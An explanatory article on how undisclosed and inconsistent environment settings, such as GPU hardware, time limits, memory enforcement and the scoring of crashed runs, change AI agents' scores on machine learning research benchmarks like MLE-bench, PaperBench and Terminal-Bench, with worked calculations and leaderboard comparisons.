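# Undisclosed and inconsistent environment settings in machine learning research benchmarks

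## How a run on a machine learning research benchmark becomes a score

Machine learning research benchmarks are shared sets of tasks that measure how well AI agents do the work of machine learning engineers and researchers, such as training models, running experiments and reproducing published results. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold (sometimes called a "harness"), which is the software that sets the model's prompts, tools, memory and search procedure, and lets it run code over many steps. Companies and academic groups publish their agents' scores, usually as a single percentage, which readers use to rank the agents.

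Every run also has environment settings, which are separate from the model and the scaffold: the hardware, the time limit, internet access, any material the developers supply beforehand, and any information the grader reveals during the run. Teams that post scores on the same benchmark often choose different settings, and often don't say which. A table can therefore list two scores together even though one agent had more time, a bigger machine or more help than the other.

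Two benchmarks from OpenAI, MLE-bench and PaperBench, show how a run becomes a score. MLE-bench grades a table of predictions, while PaperBench grades a whole code repository.

### MLE-bench: from a table of predictions to a medal rate

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) created *MLE-bench* from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. They started with 5,673 completed competitions, dropped those organised by Kaggle's community, and screened the remaining 586 by hand.

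A run covers one competition. The agent starts in a container (an isolated software environment on a single machine) that holds the competition's description, the data and a page of instructions. The prompt also gives the time limit and the hardware. The scaffold largely determines how the agent uses its time. AIDE, a scaffold written for Kaggle problems, keeps prompting the model to improve its solution until it reaches the time limit or a cap on attempts. In Chan and colleagues' tests, the general-purpose scaffolds OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes.

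The agent produces a CSV file, a plain-text table of its predictions for the test data. It can use a tool to check whether the file is formatted correctly, but not how well it would score. The agent must generate the predictions with a model it has built, and may not fill in answers from memory or look up other people's solutions.

The grader then compares the predictions with answers that the agent never saw. Kaggle often keeps the true test answers to itself even after a competition ends, so Chan and colleagues usually cut a new test set out of the public training data, normally a tenth of it. The dog-breed competition, for example, came with 10,222 training samples, of which about a thousand now serve as the test. The grader computes whatever accuracy measure the competition used and looks up where that result would have placed on the final human leaderboard. The place determines the medal,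 by Kaggle's own thresholds:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, a submission must place 200th or better to earn bronze and 14th or better to earn gold. With 80 teams, 32nd place is enough for bronze.

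The headline number is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned any medal. This measure is fairly blunt, since a submission that misses bronze by one place counts the same as one that crashed, and a gold counts the same as a bronze. In one pass through all 75 competitions, each medal is worth 1.33 percentage points. Agents' results vary a good deal from run to run, so Chan and colleagues normally ran each full experiment three times independently (three "seeds") and reported the mean with its standard error.

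They also sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. There are 22 Low-complexity competitions (under two hours), 38 Medium (two to ten hours) and 15 High (more than ten). The 22 Low ones also make up Lite, a version of the benchmark that is cheaper to run. The public leaderboard lists AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview model at about 36% on Lite and about 17% on all 75 competitions, so a Lite score should not be used as an estimate of the full score.

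### PaperBench: from a code repository to a replication score

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can replicate a research paper from scratch, using 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agent gets a paper and a short addendum in which the paper's authors clear up ambiguities. It may browse the web, except for sites on that paper's blacklist, which includes the authors' own code. At the end it must submit a repository with all its code and a script, reproduce.sh, that runs the experiments.

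The agent's own results do not count at this point. Starace and colleagues copy the repository to a fresh machine with one Nvidia A10 graphics processor (GPU) and run the script there, so that the grader can tell results the code produces from numbers the agent typed in. They cap this reproduction run at 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took only five and a half minutes on average.

Grading follows a rubric, which the agent never sees. Each rubric is a tree. The root is the statement that the paper has been reproduced, and every level below breaks the one above into narrower requirements, until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. One rubric, for a reinforcement learning paper, goes from "the necessary methods have been implemented" down to a requirement that the code sort a reward signal into 32 bins in a particular way. The end points, or leaves, number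 8,316 across the 20 papers, though very unevenly: 69 for one paper and 1,963 for another. They come in three types:

- Code Development: the source code appears to implement something correctly.
- Execution: a particular step really ran when the script ran.
- Result Match: the output agrees with a result in the paper.

Each leaf gets a 1 or a 0. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, with weights that reflect importance and not difficulty, and the score at the root is the replication score. An invented rubric with five leaves shows the arithmetic:

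| Requirement | Weight among its siblings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **1. The methods are in place** | 3 | 2/3 |
| 1a. New method written (Code Development) | 2 | 1 |
| 1b. Comparison method written (Code Development) | 1 | 0 |
| **2. The experiments have run** | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2a. Small experiment ran (Execution) | 1 | 1 |
| 2b. Large experiment ran (Execution) | 1 | 0 |
| **3. The main result agrees with the paper (Result Match)** | 1 | 0 |

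The root score is (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 0) / 6 = 3/6, or 50%, although the submission passed two of five leaves. If the agent had nearly finished debugging the large experiment when its time ran out, a few more hours would let the same model and scaffold pass requirement 2b, raising branch 2 to 1 and the root score to 4/6, or 67%. If the agent had instead run out of time before writing reproduce.sh, every Execution and Result Match leaf would score 0 and the root score would be 33%.

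A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one submission this way, so a language model, called the judge, does it. Starace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini, which cost about $66 per paper. They tested it against human grading of five replication attempts, and it got an F1 score of 0.83. (F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of true passes it finds; 1 is perfect, and random marking got 0.49.) The judge is not deterministic, so grading the same repository twice can give slightly different scores. The benchmark's main figure is the average replication score over the 20 papers.

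### What a score belongs to

A benchmark score depends on the scaffold and the scorer as well as the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) writes a score as S(m, c, j), the result model m gets under scaffold c when scorer j grades the work. In the paper's own benchmark, ComtradeBench, agents have to collect trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. On the published leaderboard, the models Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8, because the scaffold did all the retrying, cleaning and submitting. The scorer also gave a made-up set of records the same mark as the correct one.

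For MLE-bench and PaperBench, the expression needs two more variables, e for the environment settings and T for the task set, which gives S(m, c, e, T, j). A difference between two scores can be attributed to one of the five variables only if the other four match or their effects on the score are known.

Chan and colleagues' first results show what that takes in practice. The o1-preview model with AIDE earned medals in 16.9% of competitions, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with OpenHands earned them in 4.4%. Is the gap of 12.5 points due to the model or the scaffold? There is an answer only because Chan and colleagues also ran the combination in between, GPT-4o with AIDE, which got 8.7%:

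S(o1-preview, AIDE) − S(GPT-4o, OpenHands) = (16.9 − 8.7) + (8.7 − 4.4) = 8.2 + 4.3

The first bracket changes only the model, and the second changes only the scaffold. Without the middle run, the 12.5 points couldn't be divided between the two. Even with it, the division is not unique. Using o1-preview with OpenHands as the middle run, which they did not do, might have given different shares, because a scaffold can help one model more than another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, where adding one search tool to the scaffold reversed the order of two models.

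The calculation also assumes that e was constant, but it varied slightly. According to an appendix to the MLE-bench paper, OpenHands ran with a 100 GiB memory limit on machines with 440 GB. The limit may have made no difference, but it isn't obviously harmless, because the same paper reports that agents sometimes overloaded the machine's memory or disk and lost the rest of their run. This variation occurred within a single team that was trying to hold everything constant and recorded where it didn't.

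Different teams rarely use matching conditions, even for the scaffold, which is easier to match. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked at earlier results for a list of prominent models on nine agent benchmarks. Only two of the nine had results for four or more of those models with the same scaffold. The grader can differ too. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, a version of the benchmark in a public library of evaluations, has different default limits and tools, and its documentation warns users to keep the same judge model when they compare results.

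The other approach, which is sometimes possible, is to know how much a factor matters. If a careful experiment had shown that extra memory changes the medal rate by less than a point, a difference in memory could not explain a ten-point gap. But nobody can apply such a result to a setting that a team has not disclosed.

How much of the trouble comes from environment settings is debatable. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says any two scores on the same benchmark are hard to compare, but mostly blames scaffolds and the services through which evaluators reach the models. It rates the effect of the execution environment as moderate next to the scaffold's, and usually small unless the environment is broken or lets the agent cheat. That judgement rests largely on question-answering and bug-fixing benchmarks. An agent on MLE-bench spends much of its run training models, so there is less reason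 to assume that its hardware and time limit matter little. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* says that agents with different resources and time limits "aren't taking the same test".

### Why both benchmarks leave the environment open

All of this was deliberate. Chan and colleagues designed MLE-bench to be "agnostic to the methods used to solve it", and teams only have to submit a CSV file. They "encourage" developers to report the models and scaffold, whether the agent had internet access, the hardware, the runtime, any partial or complete Kaggle solutions in the agent's prompts, and other significant departures from their own setup. The list has no separate item for what the grader reveals during a run, which falls under the last item only if the team considers it significant.

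The maintainers recommend a setup that follows the one in Chan and colleagues' experiments, with 24 hours per competition on a machine with 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of memory and one A10 GPU with 24 GB of memory. They also recommend at least three seeds. But they describe the time and hardware figures as "not a strict requirement" and add "please report if you stray from these defaults".

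PaperBench's rules do not restrict runtime or computing power "in any way", and Starace and colleagues only encourage researchers to report their setups. In their main experiment, they gave agents one A10 GPU and 12 hours, a time limit they describe as a practical choice, not part of the benchmark.

This lets any agent take part. A scaffold that spreads its work over several machines, or calls five different models, can enter without a change to the rules. Cost is probably another reason to avoid a strict hardware rule. One seed of MLE-bench at the recommended setup takes 24 × 75 = 1,800 GPU hours, and Starace and colleagues put the model fees for one pass of OpenAI's o1 through PaperBench at about $8,000, not counting grading. A strict rule would exclude groups that can't get the required hardware, as well as groups that have better hardware and want to see what their agent can do with it.

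MLE-bench's human baseline, its medal thresholds, also comes from people working under varied conditions, most of which nobody recorded. Kaggle competitors often had weeks or months, and many used their own machines.

The drawback is that comparability now depends on voluntary disclosure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), on agents that operate ordinary desktop software and websites, sets a much stricter standard. It treats scores as comparable only when evaluators have fixed and published the operating system, the application versions and the scaffold's software packages. Entrants can meet every formal requirement of MLE-bench without describing the machine they used. The public leaderboard has a column for running time, but none for hardware or internet access.

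## Hardware and time limits across MLE-bench entries

By March 2026, teams outside OpenAI had submitted 24 scored entries to MLE-bench. Only one, Operand ensemble, used the recommended setup. Seventeen entries had a limit of 24 hours per competition, six had 12 hours, and one had 36.

The machines differed more than the time limits did. The table shows eight setups as the teams described them in their submissions, papers or code. OpenAI's own AIDE entry, which used the recommended setup, comes first for reference. A vCPU is a virtual processor core. Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) compiled a similar list in *MARS*, a paper on a Google agent of the same name, and their details for R&D-Agent and ML-Master 2.0 match those in the table. MARS+ is the larger version of their agent.

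| Agent | Main model | Hours | vCPUs, memory | GPU | Medal rate, all 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 36, 440 GB | 1 × A10 | 17.1% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 12, 220 GB | 1 × V100 | 35.1% |
| Neo | undisclosed | 36 | 24, 144 GB | 1 × A100 | 34.2% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 36, 252 GB | 2 × RTX 4090 | 56.4% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 64, 500 GB | 1 × A800 | 59.6% |
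| PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 / 24 | 40, 240 GB | 1 × H100 | 52.0% / 61.3% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 21, 234 GB | 1 × H200 | 61.3% |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 48, 220 GB | 2 × H100 | 62.7% |

Nvidia's data sheets allow a rough comparison of the GPUs. For 16-bit arithmetic, which does most of the work in training neural networks, the peak rate is about 125 trillion operations a second for both the V100 and the A10. It is 312 trillion for the A100 and A800, and 989 trillion for the H200 and the faster version of the H100. MARS+ therefore had about 16 times the peak rate of R&D-Agent, or 12 times if its H100s were the slower version. It also ran for twice as long, which gives

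(2 × 989 × 24) / (1 × 125 × 12) ≈ 32

times as much peak computation per competition. (A figure of seven times circulated in the 2026 dispute over the leaderboard, but that is closer to the ratio between two H100s and one A100.) The spread in processor cores is smaller. Famou-Agent's 64 vCPUs are 1.8 times the recommended number, and R&D-Agent's 12 are a third of it.

Some of these descriptions are probably incomplete. Famou-Agent's hardware is listed as a single A800, but Chen and colleagues describe the original version, listed with the same hardware, as evaluating solutions concurrently across distributed computing resources. If those resources included other GPUs, the agent had more hardware than was listed. LoongFlow, an entry not in the table, is listed with two A10s or two H20s, so the runs behind its one score may have used different hardware.

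### Why faster hardware can raise a score

An MLE-bench agent works by trial and error. It writes a program, trains a model with it, checks the result on data it has set aside, and tries again. Under a fixed limit on elapsed time, the number of tries is roughly

n = K × T / (m + c/s)

where K is the number of experiments the agent runs at once, T is the time limit, m is the time the language model spends thinking and writing code for each experiment, c is the computing time on some reference machine, and s is how many times faster the actual machine is.

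Suppose that in each experiment, the agent's language model takes 10 minutes and training takes 80 minutes on an A10. The agent can complete 16 experiments in 24 hours. A GPU eight times as fast cuts training to 10 minutes, so the agent can complete 72. With two of those GPUs running separate searches in parallel, it can complete 144. The peak compute rate is then sixteen times as high, but the agent completes only nine times as many experiments because the faster GPUs don't reduce the language model's 10 minutes.

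If the data is a small table of numbers and training takes two minutes, the same agent would run 120 experiments, and a GPU eight times faster would raise that to only about 140. Many programs for such data don't use the GPU at all. The same hardware can therefore make a large difference in one competition and almost none in another.

Agents can run the fewest experiments on the heavy competitions. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026), a paper on a research agent from Meta, estimates that an agent that waits for each experiment to finish can evaluate only about 1 to 20 candidate solutions a day on such tasks. Faster hardware lets an agent finish more candidates, so it can submit the best one or average several. It also lets the agent train larger models within the time limit. A card with more memory can hold models that won't fit on a smaller one; the H200 has 141 GB, against 24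 GB on the A10.

This last benefit depends on how well the agent picks a submission, which it must do without seeing the test answers. An agent that picks badly can waste a lot of extra computing.

### The 2024 experiments

The first evidence suggested that hardware made little difference. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o with AIDE on three versions of their standard machine. It won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no GPU (standard error 1.0 points), 8.7% with one A10 (0.5), and 10.2% with two (2.0). Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

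Chan and colleagues also gave the same agent, AIDE, 100 hours instead of 24 and raised its cap on attempts from 500 to 5,000. Its medal rate rose by 3.1 points to 11.8%, a gain that reflects both changes together. AIDE won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added others slowly after. When they graded its best attempt every hour, the number of medals sometimes went down because AIDE had replaced a good solution with one that only looked better.

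The GPU experiment measured how GPT-4o performs when a second GPU is available, not how an agent performs when it uses one, so the result does not support a general claim about MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues looked through several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. The agents in their experiments also rarely considered how long their code would take to run.

On the leaderboard, GPT-4o wins about four of its six or seven medals per pass in the easier, Low-complexity competitions. Many of these have small datasets, so a GPU adds little. The test was also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The gap between one GPU and two was 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −2.5 to +5.5.

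AIDE tried one solution at a time. Several later entries search in parallel, so they can use a second GPU, or a single large one, from the start. MARS+, for instance, runs two search trees at once on its two H100s.

### What more GPUs do for an agent that uses them

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this directly. Their agent, AIRA2, keeps a pool of solutions and hands each free GPU a new job: improve one of the solutions, or combine two. They ran it with 1, 4 and 8 H200s on 30 of the MLE-bench competitions (5 Low, 20 Medium and 5 High), three times each, with Gemini 3 Pro throughout. Each task ran for 72 hours, and the earlier columns are points along the way. These were the medal rates:

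| GPUs | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 41.1% | 51.1% |
| 4 | 37.8% | 55.6% | 62.2% |
| 8 | 38.9% | 57.8% | 61.1% |

At 24 hours, going from one GPU to eight added 16.7 points. Replacing Gemini 3 Pro with its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on eight GPUs added 14.4. So extra hardware alone could make an agent look as if it used a newer model. Nearly all the gain from adding GPUs came from going from one to four. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the experiment can't show whether eight GPUs do better than four.

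Each GPU came with 12 processor cores, 120 GB of memory and a sub-agent that made its own calls to the language model. Using eight GPUs therefore also meant eight times the cores, memory, sub-agents and model use. The experiment measures the combined effect of these increases, so the result can't be attributed to hardware alone, and the GPUs' share of it is unknown.

Most of the benefit seems to come from fitting more GPU time into the same day. Eight GPUs for three hours use 24 GPU-hours, the same as one GPU for a day, and the medal rates are close (38.9% and 41.1%). A time limit in hours doesn't capture this, because one entry can use several times as much GPU time as another within the same 24 hours.

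Extra GPUs did not always help. In one variant, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept the eight GPUs but had each sub-agent start from scratch, with no access to the others' solutions. This variant improved quickly for a few hours, then levelled off at about the performance the ordinary one-GPU agent eventually reached. In another eight-GPU variant, the agent scored its own work on data splits it chose itself, as earlier agents did. Its medal rate rose only from 46.5% at 24 hours to 47.5% at 72 hours. They report that AIRA-dojo, Meta's earlier agent, got worse over long runs, and they attribute this to noise in the agent's scoring of its own solutions.

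They also fitted a formula to the results. It predicts percentile rank, the agent's position on the human leaderboard on a scale where 100 is first place, from the number of GPUs N and the time t:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

With base-10 logarithms and t in hours, this gives 57.4 for one GPU at 24 hours, close to the measured 56.8. It gives 53.0 at 12 hours and 59.7 at 36 hours. Going from the shortest to the longest time limit on the leaderboard would thus raise the same agent's score by nearly seven percentile points, and adding a second GPU at 24 hours would raise it by about seven. These numbers are for AIRA2 on H200s, and an agent that shares less between its workers would have a different curve.

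Leaderboard entries rarely isolate the effect of a single change. MARS won medals in 56.0% of competitions on one A100 with 12 vCPUs, and MARS+ in 62.7% on two H100s with 48 vCPUs. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro for both, but MARS+ also added a second search tree, so the 6.7-point gain reflects both changes. Another Google agent, MLE-STAR-Pro, rose from 38.7% to 44.0% between two entries that both used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The time limit also doubled, the peak GPU rate rose about fivefold, and the scaffold went from version 1.0 to 1.5, so it is impossible to tell from the scores whether version 1.5 is better.

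Some pairs of entries also differ greatly in hardware but barely in score. AIRA-dojo with o3 scored 31.6% on an H200, and R&D-Agent with o3 and GPT-4.1 scored 30.2% on a V100, which has about an eighth of the H200's peak rate. Both had 24 hours. R&D-Agent's scaffold may have made up for the slower card, or AIRA-dojo may have gained little from its faster one. Either way, dividing scores by GPU speed would be a bad way to correct for hardware.

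### What more time does

PiEvolve's two entries give the cleanest comparison of time limits on the leaderboard because they have the same date, models and hardware (an H100 with 40 vCPUs and 240 GB of memory). PiEvolve won medals in 52.0% of competitions with 12 hours and 61.3% with 24 hours, or 39 and 46 medals per pass. Five of the seven extra medals came from the Medium competitions, which fits the idea that time matters most where a sensible solution takes substantial work but is within the agent's reach.

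The standard error of each score is 0.8 points, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the 9.3-point gap. Missing runs are a more serious concern, because the leaderboard marks both scores as having some incomplete repetitions, with each missing result counted as a failure. If the 12-hour entry had more missing results than the 24-hour one, this scoring rule would account for part of the gap.

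Other agents gained less from each doubling of time. MARS with Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 28.4% at 4 hours to 43.1% at 24, or about 5.7 points per doubling. AIRA2 on one GPU gained about 6.3 points per doubling, both from 3 to 24 hours and from 24 to 72. On eight GPUs it gained as much up to 24 hours but only about 2 points per doubling after that. In the 100-hour experiment, GPT-4o with AIDE gained about 1.5 points per doubling. The agents of 2025 and 2026 clearly gain more from extra hours than GPT-4o did, but no single rate converts hours into medals. With the same model and machine, MARS scored higher in 4 hours than AIDE did in 24 (23.1%).

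### A time sweep with current models

All these agents ran on models that are now outdated. The best evidence on current models comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), which sets 26 long engineering tasks in software, machine learning, physical engineering and scientific computing. An agent might have to speed up a database, design an aircraft or train a small language model to solve chess puzzles. The normal time limits range from 4 to 18 hours. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 means matching an estimate of the best attainable result.

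For the sweep, Cole and colleagues ran six models on every task at 1/128 of the normal limit, then 1/64, and so on up to half. They made four attempts per task at each setting and compared these with eight attempts at the full limit. Everything else stayed the same, apart from the time stated in the instructions. The table shows some of the steps:

| Model | 1/128 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full limit |
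|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 14.3 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 21.1 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 17.7 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 |

Every model improved with every doubling, but by very different amounts, so the order of the models changed. Astra was about seven points ahead of Fable at 1/16 of the limit, roughly level with it at a quarter, and ten points behind at the full limit. The last doubling added 11.1 points for Fable, 10.0 for Opus, 5.6 for Astra and 4.0 for Sol. If one team had run Fable at half the limit and another had run Astra at the full limit, a leaderboard would have shown scores of 43.5 and 44.2, and most readers would have considered the two models tied.

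The right correction for a longer run depends on the model, and presumably on the scaffold too. This makes comparisons harder than if doubling the time always added, for example, eight points, which a reader could subtract from the longer run's score.

The limit also affected runs that never reached it. Opus scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges when Cole and colleagues told it that it had eight hours instead of four. No run hit its limit, and most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours (38 of 48 on the aircraft, 40 of 48 on the storm surges). Opus reads its deadline near the start and paces its work accordingly. In the aircraft task, which allows twelve test flights, it typically used the last one after 51 minutes under the four-hour limit and after 79 minutes under the eight-hour limit.

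GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked on the aircraft task for roughly an hour and a half whether the stated limit was eight or sixteen hours, and it scored the same under both limits.

For some models, then, the time limit stated in the prompt is a setting separate from the actual running time. A team that reports "average running time: 3 hours" omits important information if the prompt told the agent it had 24. This also makes the two PiEvolve entries harder to compare. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the 12-hour entry comes from separate runs with a 12-hour deadline or from the 24-hour runs at their midpoint, and an agent told it had only 12 hours might have used them differently.

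The sizes of these effects won't carry over directly to MLE-bench. Only seven of the 26 OWE-Bench tasks provide a GPU, scores are continuous whereas MLE-bench counts medals, and Cole and colleagues chose tasks on which leading agents did poorly, which leaves more room for improvement. I expect the change in the agents' ranking to generalize better, since it requires only that some agents use extra time better than others, and the MLE-bench results also suggest this.

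### Two entries at 61.33%

MLEvolve and the longer PiEvolve entry both have a medal rate of 61.33%. MLEvolve had 12 hours on an H200, and PiEvolve had 24 hours on an H100. Because the GPUs differ as well as the time limits, these figures don't establish whether MLEvolve is twice as efficient.

PiEvolve and MLEvolve each won an average of 46 medals in 75 competitions, each under its own conditions. Their medal rates were identical on the Low competitions, while PiEvolve was slightly ahead on Medium and MLEvolve on High. The standard errors are 1.3 and 0.8 points, so the tie is compatible with a true difference of about three points in either direction.

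PiEvolve's 12-hour entry is a better comparison than the tied one because MLEvolve also ran for 12 hours. The MLEvolve entry as a whole scored higher, 61.3% to 52.0%, with fewer processor cores, 21 against 40. The two GPUs have about the same peak rate, so raw GPU speed probably doesn't explain the difference.

Any of several differences could account for some of MLEvolve's nine-point lead over PiEvolve, so the lead doesn't establish that MLEvolve has the better scaffold. MLEvolve ran on an H200 with 141 GB of memory and PiEvolve on an H100 with 96 GB, which could matter in competitions that reward large models. Both agents rely mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, but PiEvolve also uses GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini for some parts. MLEvolve comes with a prepared store of advice on which models to try, and PiEvolve, going by its paper, does not. PiEvolve's score also counts missing runs as failures, so it may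 be too low.

The scores also don't show how MLEvolve would perform with another 12 hours. It might gain nine points, as PiEvolve did, or its score might already have levelled off, like that of the AIRA2 variant whose sub-agents worked alone. A 24-hour run of MLEvolve on PiEvolve's machine would answer this, but the leaderboard had none as of March 2026.

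## How limits are enforced and time is counted

Two teams can report the same hardware and the same number of hours and still run different tests. A reported limit of "440 GB, 24 hours" does not specify what happens to a run that briefly needs 450 GB, or whether the 24 hours include time the agent spends waiting for its language model to reply.

The best evidence on memory comes from an experiment on infrastructure noise that Anthropic published in 2026, which used Terminal-Bench 2.0. This benchmark has 89 tasks that an agent carries out at a command line, such as compiling a large program or moving a statistical model from one library to another. Its maintainers recommend a number of processor cores and an amount of memory for each task.

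### The guarantee and the kill threshold

Container software has two separate memory settings. The guaranteed allocation, or floor, is the memory the machine reserves for the container from the start. The kill threshold, or ceiling, is the amount of memory use at which the system terminates the container.

Suppose a task's specification is 4 GB of memory. Two teams each guarantee the container 4 GB, but one kills it at 4 GB and the other at 12 GB. Both can truthfully report "4 GB", but if an agent briefly uses 5 GB while installing software, the run ends on the first team's machine and continues on the second's.

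When Anthropic set up its own runs, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's cluster treated each resource specification as both a guaranteed minimum and a maximum. The leaderboard ran on another provider's system, which let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

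Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict enforcement (1x) to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks throughout. It gives figures for three of them:

| Ceiling, relative to the specification | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

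Raising the limit from 1x to 3x removed well over half of the crashes but did not significantly change the success rate. Most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent was pursuing an approach that wasn't leading to a correct solution when it ran out of memory.

Above 3x the pattern changed, with errors falling by another 1.6 points but success rising by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the rise. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that only work with plenty of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

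The memory limit can change what a benchmark measures, as the task bn-fit-modify shows. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how a set of variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the usual Python data science packages. This works under a high memory limit, but under a low one the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The task therefore partly tests whether a model's first approach happens to use little memory when the limit is low, and mostly tests whether the model can do the statistics when it is high. Both are reasonable to test, but they can produce different model rankings.

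Anthropic also varied memory on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software, using 227 problems with ten attempts at each. The success rate rose steadily with memory but was only 1.54 percentage points higher at five times the baseline memory. These tasks need less memory, so a smaller effect makes sense. Anthropic reports no significance test for this figure, which makes it weaker evidence than the Terminal-Bench result.

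### Results from other models

The closest independent check comes from Amazon's AWS AI Labs. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran 13 closed models on Terminal-Bench 2 five times each with the benchmark's memory and time limits, and five times without them. These are some of the results:

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain |
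|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7% | 74.2% | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

All 13 models scored higher without the limits, by 5.6 points on average. GPT-5.2 without limits would appear to beat Gemini 3.1 Pro with them, 74.6% to 72.1%, although Gemini scored higher when both models ran with limits and when both ran without them. Readers could easily make such a mismatched comparison with published scores because, according to Gupta and colleagues, most model providers report Terminal-Bench 2 scores with the limits in place, but the Qwen scores come from runs without them.

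Gupta and colleagues lifted the memory and time limits together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that kept timing out, including two that involve training a model (caffe-cifar-10 and train-fasttext).

The recommended budgets were sometimes too small. Terminal-Bench (2026) found eight tasks in version 2.0 on which at least one valid approach could not finish reliably, and corrected them in version 2.1 along with 20 other faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on the two versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order). That stability is reassuring only when all agents are tested on the same version. If one team uses the old version and another uses the new one, the difference between their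 scores includes the effect of the version change.

### What a crashed run counts as

Teams also differ in how they score runs that are cut short. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the agent, whatever the cause. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark on speeding up programs, excludes runs interrupted by a failure of the model's API (the online service that supplies the model's replies), but keeps runs in which the agent used too much memory. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a test of memory systems for coding agents, requires rerunning any run interrupted by an API failure or a container crash.

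Whether a team counts crashed runs as failures or drops them can change the reported score. Suppose 5.8% of runs crash, as in Anthropic's strict configuration, and the agent solves 60% of the others. The score is 0.942 × 60 = 56.5% if crashes count as failures and 60% if the team drops them, a gap of 3.5 points on the same set of runs.

### What the clock counts

Most agent benchmarks limit wall-clock time, the time that passes on an ordinary clock, but they still need to define what counts toward the limit. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026), a benchmark of small Kaggle-style tasks, gives an unusually exact definition. The clock runs from the start of the run until the agent finishes, and excludes checking and scoring the submission. A run that exceeds the limit by more than a small grace period counts as a timeout, even if it has already produced a valid file. In OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues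 instead stop the agent at the limit and grade whatever it has at that point. An agent that saves a good solution early and is still improving it at the deadline would therefore score nothing on TML-bench but keep its score on OWE-Bench.

A wall-clock limit also counts delays unrelated to the agent's work. Gupta and colleagues saw two such delays in their logs. When too many runs shared one model service, slow replies and retries used up the time for solving the task. When several runs shared one machine, they also shared its network connection, which slowed the downloads that nearly every task needs. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the API was slower when busy, but did not measure the effect.

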